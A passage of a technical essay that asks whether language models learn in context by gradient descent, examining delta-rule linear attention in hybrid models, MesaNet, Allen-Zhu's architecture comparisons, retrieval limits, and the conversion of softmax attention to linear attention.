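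More decisive tests would use prompts for which the accounts predict different answers. The regression problem with two possible rules is one example, because gradient descent from zero would give 1 and a preference for the simple rule would give 2. Deora and colleagues used it only on transformers they had trained themselves, but it could also be put in a language model's prompt.

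## What do language models with linear attention layers add to the evidence?

In the toy setting, linear attention is a simplification that makes the algebra tractable. Some large language models now use it in most of their layers, and many of those layers perform an explicit gradient step for each token they process.

### Hybrid models

Developers use linear attention mainly to save memory. A softmax layer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the length of the text. A linear layer instead adds information from each token to one matrix of fixed size. Hybrid models combine both kinds of layer. Qwen3-Next was an early example. *Kimi Linear* introduces another and describes it as the first of its kind to outperform full softmax attention in fair comparisons.

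Several later models have about three linear attention layers for every softmax attention layer. Most of these models are sparse, meaning only some of their parameters are active for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Type of linear layer | Linear to softmax layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) | Kimi Delta Attention | 69 to 24 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion (6 billion active) | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |
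| AliceAI-Foundation | 80 billion (3 billion active) | Kimi Delta Attention | 3 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 3 to 1 |

The figures for K3 come from the model card published by Kimi, its developer, and those for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next come from the Qwen team's report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes the third model, and *TokenGate* (2026) and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describe Qwen3.5. K3 is close to the frontier. In the launch post, Kimi ranks it below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but above the other models it tested.

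Linear layers don't seem to reduce these models' quality much. The Qwen team trained three models with 25 billion parameters on the same amount of text. The hybrid with Gated DeltaNet averaged 53.8 per cent on nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9 for full softmax attention. A third model, in which most softmax layers could attend only to the nearest 128 tokens, scored 51.2. This model achieved about a third of the hybrid's gain without any linear attention, and the Qwen team says the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the rest.

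According to *What Broke & Why*, removing Qwen3.5's linear attention layers multiplies its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by more than 35,000, while removing its softmax attention layers multiplies it by about 82. The model clearly depends on its linear layers, but it has three times as many of them as softmax layers, so this is not a fair comparison of their importance.

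### The delta rule

Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention are both versions of the delta rule. The layer keeps a matrix S. For each token it computes a key k, a value v and a rate b, then updates the matrix by

$$S \leftarrow S + b\,(v - Sk)\,k^\top .$$

Sk is the value the matrix currently predicts from the key, so v − Sk is the prediction error. The gradient of $\frac12\lVert v - Sk\rVert^2$ with respect to S is $-(v - Sk)k^\top$. The update is therefore one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate b. The layer multiplies S by the token's query vector to produce its output.

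Plain linear attention adds $vk^\top$ to its state $S$ at each token, without subtracting the prediction $Sk$. The sum of these terms is the toy construction's single gradient step from zero, but the token-by-token process is different. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes each addition as a gradient step on $-v^\top S k$. This loss has no minimum, and its gradient stays the same even when $S$ already predicts $v$ correctly.

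Suppose the layer reads two pairs with overlapping keys. The first key is (1, 0), the second is (0.6, 0.8), and both have the value 1. The table shows S after the layer has read both pairs, and the value S then predicts for each key.

| Method | S | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Delta rule with b = 1 | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1 |
| Least squares | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

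Plain linear attention counts the shared direction twice. The delta rule predicts the second pair correctly but introduces an error in its prediction for the first. If the layer processed both pairs again, its prediction for the first key would improve from 1.24 to 1.09.

Gated DeltaNet also multiplies S by a number between 0 and 1 before each update, so that old information fades. Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate number for each feature of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that Kimi Delta Attention is the same as Gated DeltaNet when all these numbers are equal.

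These layers also avoid the toy layer's sensitivity to the scale of its inputs. Qwen's layers scale every key to length one and compute b from the current token. Because the key has length one, each update leaves a fraction 1 − b of the error on the current pair, however large the original input was.

### Solving the regression in each layer

The Mesa layer in von Oswald and colleagues' model does not take a gradient step at all. At every token, it finds the matrix with the lowest squared error on all the pairs so far, plus a penalty on large weights. Without forgetting, this is ridge regression, and the output for a query vector q is

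$$G\,(H + \Lambda)^{-1} q, \qquad G = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad H = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top ,$$

where Λ sets the penalty. The layer doesn't need to store past tokens because it can update G and H as it reads. It computes the product $(H + \Lambda)^{-1}q$ by the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way to solve linear equations. With no iterations, the layer is ordinary linear attention with gates. With k iterations, it takes about k times as much arithmetic.

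Among models trained on text with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters, MesaNet had lower perplexity at every size than DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, two other recurrent designs and a transformer built from the same parts. This suggests that solving the regressions more accurately helps a model predict text, although MesaNet also needs more computation.

The recurrent models, including MesaNet, did better than transformers early in the sequence but worse at later tokens, a difference the averages don't show. MesaNet outperformed the other recurrent models on tests of in-context learning and of recall from the prompt, but still trailed the transformer on recall. The transformer has no regression built into its layers, so solving a regression exactly in every layer evidently can't replace everything that softmax attention does.

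### From keys to values is not from questions to answers

Delta-rule layers answer part of the question about mechanism. Their implicit model is the matrix S, and each token updates S by one gradient step on a squared error. At a given point in the text, S is the same for every query, unlike the weight patches in the rewriting theorems. But the layer's design guarantees all of this, even in an untrained network.

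These layers are poor evidence about mesa-optimisation because engineers wrote the optimiser into the architecture, and training determines only what it works on. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with optimisers that training produces unintentionally.

The regression also need not be related to the task in the prompt. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes linear attention as a model that takes one gradient step to reconstruct each token from a transformed version of itself, so the regression's input and target both come from the same token's vector. Ordinary training determines the transformations.

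In the prompt about capitals, for example, a layer would fit values to keys for "Japan", the colon and "Tokyo" alike. The key at "Tokyo" could contain information about "Japan", because the layer first mixes each token with its recent neighbours. In that case, S would associate Japan with Tokyo. But S can only return combinations of the values it has stored, so if these represent Tokyo, Nairobi and Lima, it can't return Oslo for Norway. The model could still output Oslo if the values represented something more general, such as "a capital city", and later layers supplied the name. It would then be recognising a familiar task with the help of a gradient step, not learning the task by gradient descent.

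A real match is more plausible for in-context regression, because the keys could represent x and the values could represent y. But a hybrid model also has softmax layers and MLPs, which could solve the problem another way.

Delta-rule layers make the hypothesis easier to test because researchers already know where the implicit model is. They could save S after the demonstrations and check whether it predicts each demonstration's output from its input. If the model learns the task through S, inserting that S into a run without demonstrations should restore its performance, and setting b to zero only at the demonstrations should remove it.

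### How much does correcting the error help?

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared additive layers with delta-rule layers in language models trained from scratch. He gave both types the same memory size, division of parameters and batches of text, one trillion tokens in all. He also trained versions with Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it. The table shows the average score on 13 standard benchmarks, in per cent.

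| Parameters | Additive | Delta rule | Additive with Canon | Delta rule with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

The delta rule performs better at every size without Canon layers, but adding them removes its advantage, and even the training losses of the two types nearly coincide. Allen-Zhu suspects that the delta rule helps mainly by making the last few tokens easier to use, which Canon layers do directly with less than 0.2 per cent more parameters.

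If so, a language model can contain gradient descent in most of its layers and benefit from it mainly for reasons other than learning from demonstrations. Allen-Zhu's comment that "existence is cheap; learnability is everything" expresses a distinction close to the one between the possibility and actuality theses.

The comparison has two limitations. First, the benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, so a tie on them is weak evidence about learning from a prompt. However, the two types with Canon layers were also within half a point of each other on a set of tests that require finding information in a supplied passage. Second, the additive layers had a separate decay rate for each feature of the key, while the delta-rule layers had one rate per head. This finer control over forgetting may have made up for the lack of error correction. Kimi Delta Attention has both, and in AliceAI-Foundation,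 switching to it from Gated DeltaNet reduced the loss by about 0.02 and improved mathematics scores by two to six points. But finer control can't be the whole explanation for the tie, since the additive layers already had it when they were behind.

### Retrieval from the prompt

Standard benchmarks also did not reveal a large difference between linear models and transformers. Allen-Zhu gave each model the birth years of five people, in five sentences spread through unrelated Wikipedia text, and then asked for one of the years. Without the extra text, every model was right at least 99 per cent of the time. The table gives the results, in per cent, for models with 8 billion parameters.

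| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Purely linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | at least 99.5 | 94.9 to 98.2 |
| 2,000 | more than 97 | at most 68.2 |
| 4,000 | 94.6 with Canon layers | at most 50.2 |

Smaller linear models did worse. One with 1.3 billion parameters fell to 72.5 per cent with only 500 unrelated tokens, although it had been trained on sequences of 16,000 tokens.

The algebra of linear attention suggests that this is hard because stored pairs interfere with each other. The keys in these models have 128 entries per head, and two random keys of length one have an average squared inner product of 1/128. If an additive head stored 500 unrelated pairs equally, the interference would be about twice as large as the value being retrieved, and with 2,000 pairs it would be about four times as large as that value. The delta rule can reduce interference, but no matrix can store more than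 128 arbitrary pairs exactly with keys of this size.

A head therefore has to ignore most tokens. Allen-Zhu points out that five facts would easily fit in memory, so the hard part is learning which tokens to keep before the question arrives. This also fits his finding that the same models do very well at finding a single artificial sentence about a "magic number", which stands out from the surrounding text. Softmax attention can focus on one position after the question arrives.

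Linear layers may still be good at in-context regression despite these failures. When all the pairs follow one rule, adding them together averages out the noise, and each new demonstration improves the estimate. The toy results cover this situation, which suits linear attention best. Birth years have no common rule, so each new pair only adds interference.

Allen-Zhu suggests that hybrid models need their softmax layers to recall information from more than a few hundred tokens back, while their linear layers handle stored knowledge and very short contexts. His experiments give some reason to expect this split but don't test it directly. If he is right, a model like Kimi K3 may learn from a long list of demonstrations largely through its softmax layers, the quarter of its layers that don't take explicit gradient steps.

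### Do synthetic findings hold in real pretraining?

The same experiments also tested predictions from much smaller models. Allen-Zhu had earlier compared architectures on synthetic tasks, using models with fewer than 100 million parameters. In those tests, Canon layers improved transformers, helped additive layers more than delta-rule layers, and brought the two types to about equal performance. Linear models were worse at retrieval. All four findings held in models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on at least one trillion tokens of real text.

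Most of the gains had not shown up in an intermediate test with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, where variation between runs was larger than the effects. Failing to find a toy model's result in a language model of modest size is therefore not always evidence against the result.

One prediction remains untested. In the synthetic tasks, linear models learned more slowly than transformers to answer questions that require two steps, such as finding the birth year of someone born in the same year as another person. After pretraining on text, almost every model scored close to chance on such questions, so a comparison is impossible. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, scoring about 50 per cent when guessing would score 33.

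These successes show that findings from small synthetic experiments about which architecture performs better at a skill can also hold for text. They don't show whether the models share an algorithm. The synthetic tasks were also designed to resemble skills that language models need, while random linear regression was not.

### Converting softmax models to linear ones

If researchers could replace the softmax layers of a trained language model with linear ones and keep its abilities, the linear simplification would be less drastic than it looks. *Ghost in the Kernel* (Liu and Zhou, 2026) provides theory for such a conversion. The standard method replaces the exponential of the similarity score with an inner product of features, $\varphi(q)^\top\varphi(k)$. The layer can then sum the products of values and key features once and use the result for every query.

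A simple version takes the features from the power series

$$e^{s} \approx 1 + s + \frac{s^2}{2}, \qquad s = k^\top q .$$

If the keys have 128 entries, this requires 8,385 features. If only five directions affect the score, it requires 21. Liu and Zhou observe that the eigenvalues of products of attention weight matrices in language models fall off quickly, so a few directions matter much more than the others. They prove that, under this condition and some others, a linear transformer can approximate attention at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension of the input. They also propose activation functions and a training loss for the conversion, based on the original model's weights and data.

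The proof treats the tokens in a context as independent samples from one distribution, but real text doesn't meet that assumption. The series above also approximates the exponential poorly when scores are large. For softmax to give one token 90 per cent of the attention among 500 others with a score of zero, that token needs a score of about 8.4. The exponential of 8.4 is about 4,500, but the series gives 45, which would reduce the token's share to about 8 per cent. Better features could approximate the exponential more closely, but the birth-year test requires this kind of sharp attention, so retrieval is likely to be one of the hardest abilities to preserve.

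Even a perfect conversion would not show that the original model learns by gradient descent, because the keys and values in the converted layers need not represent the task in the prompt.
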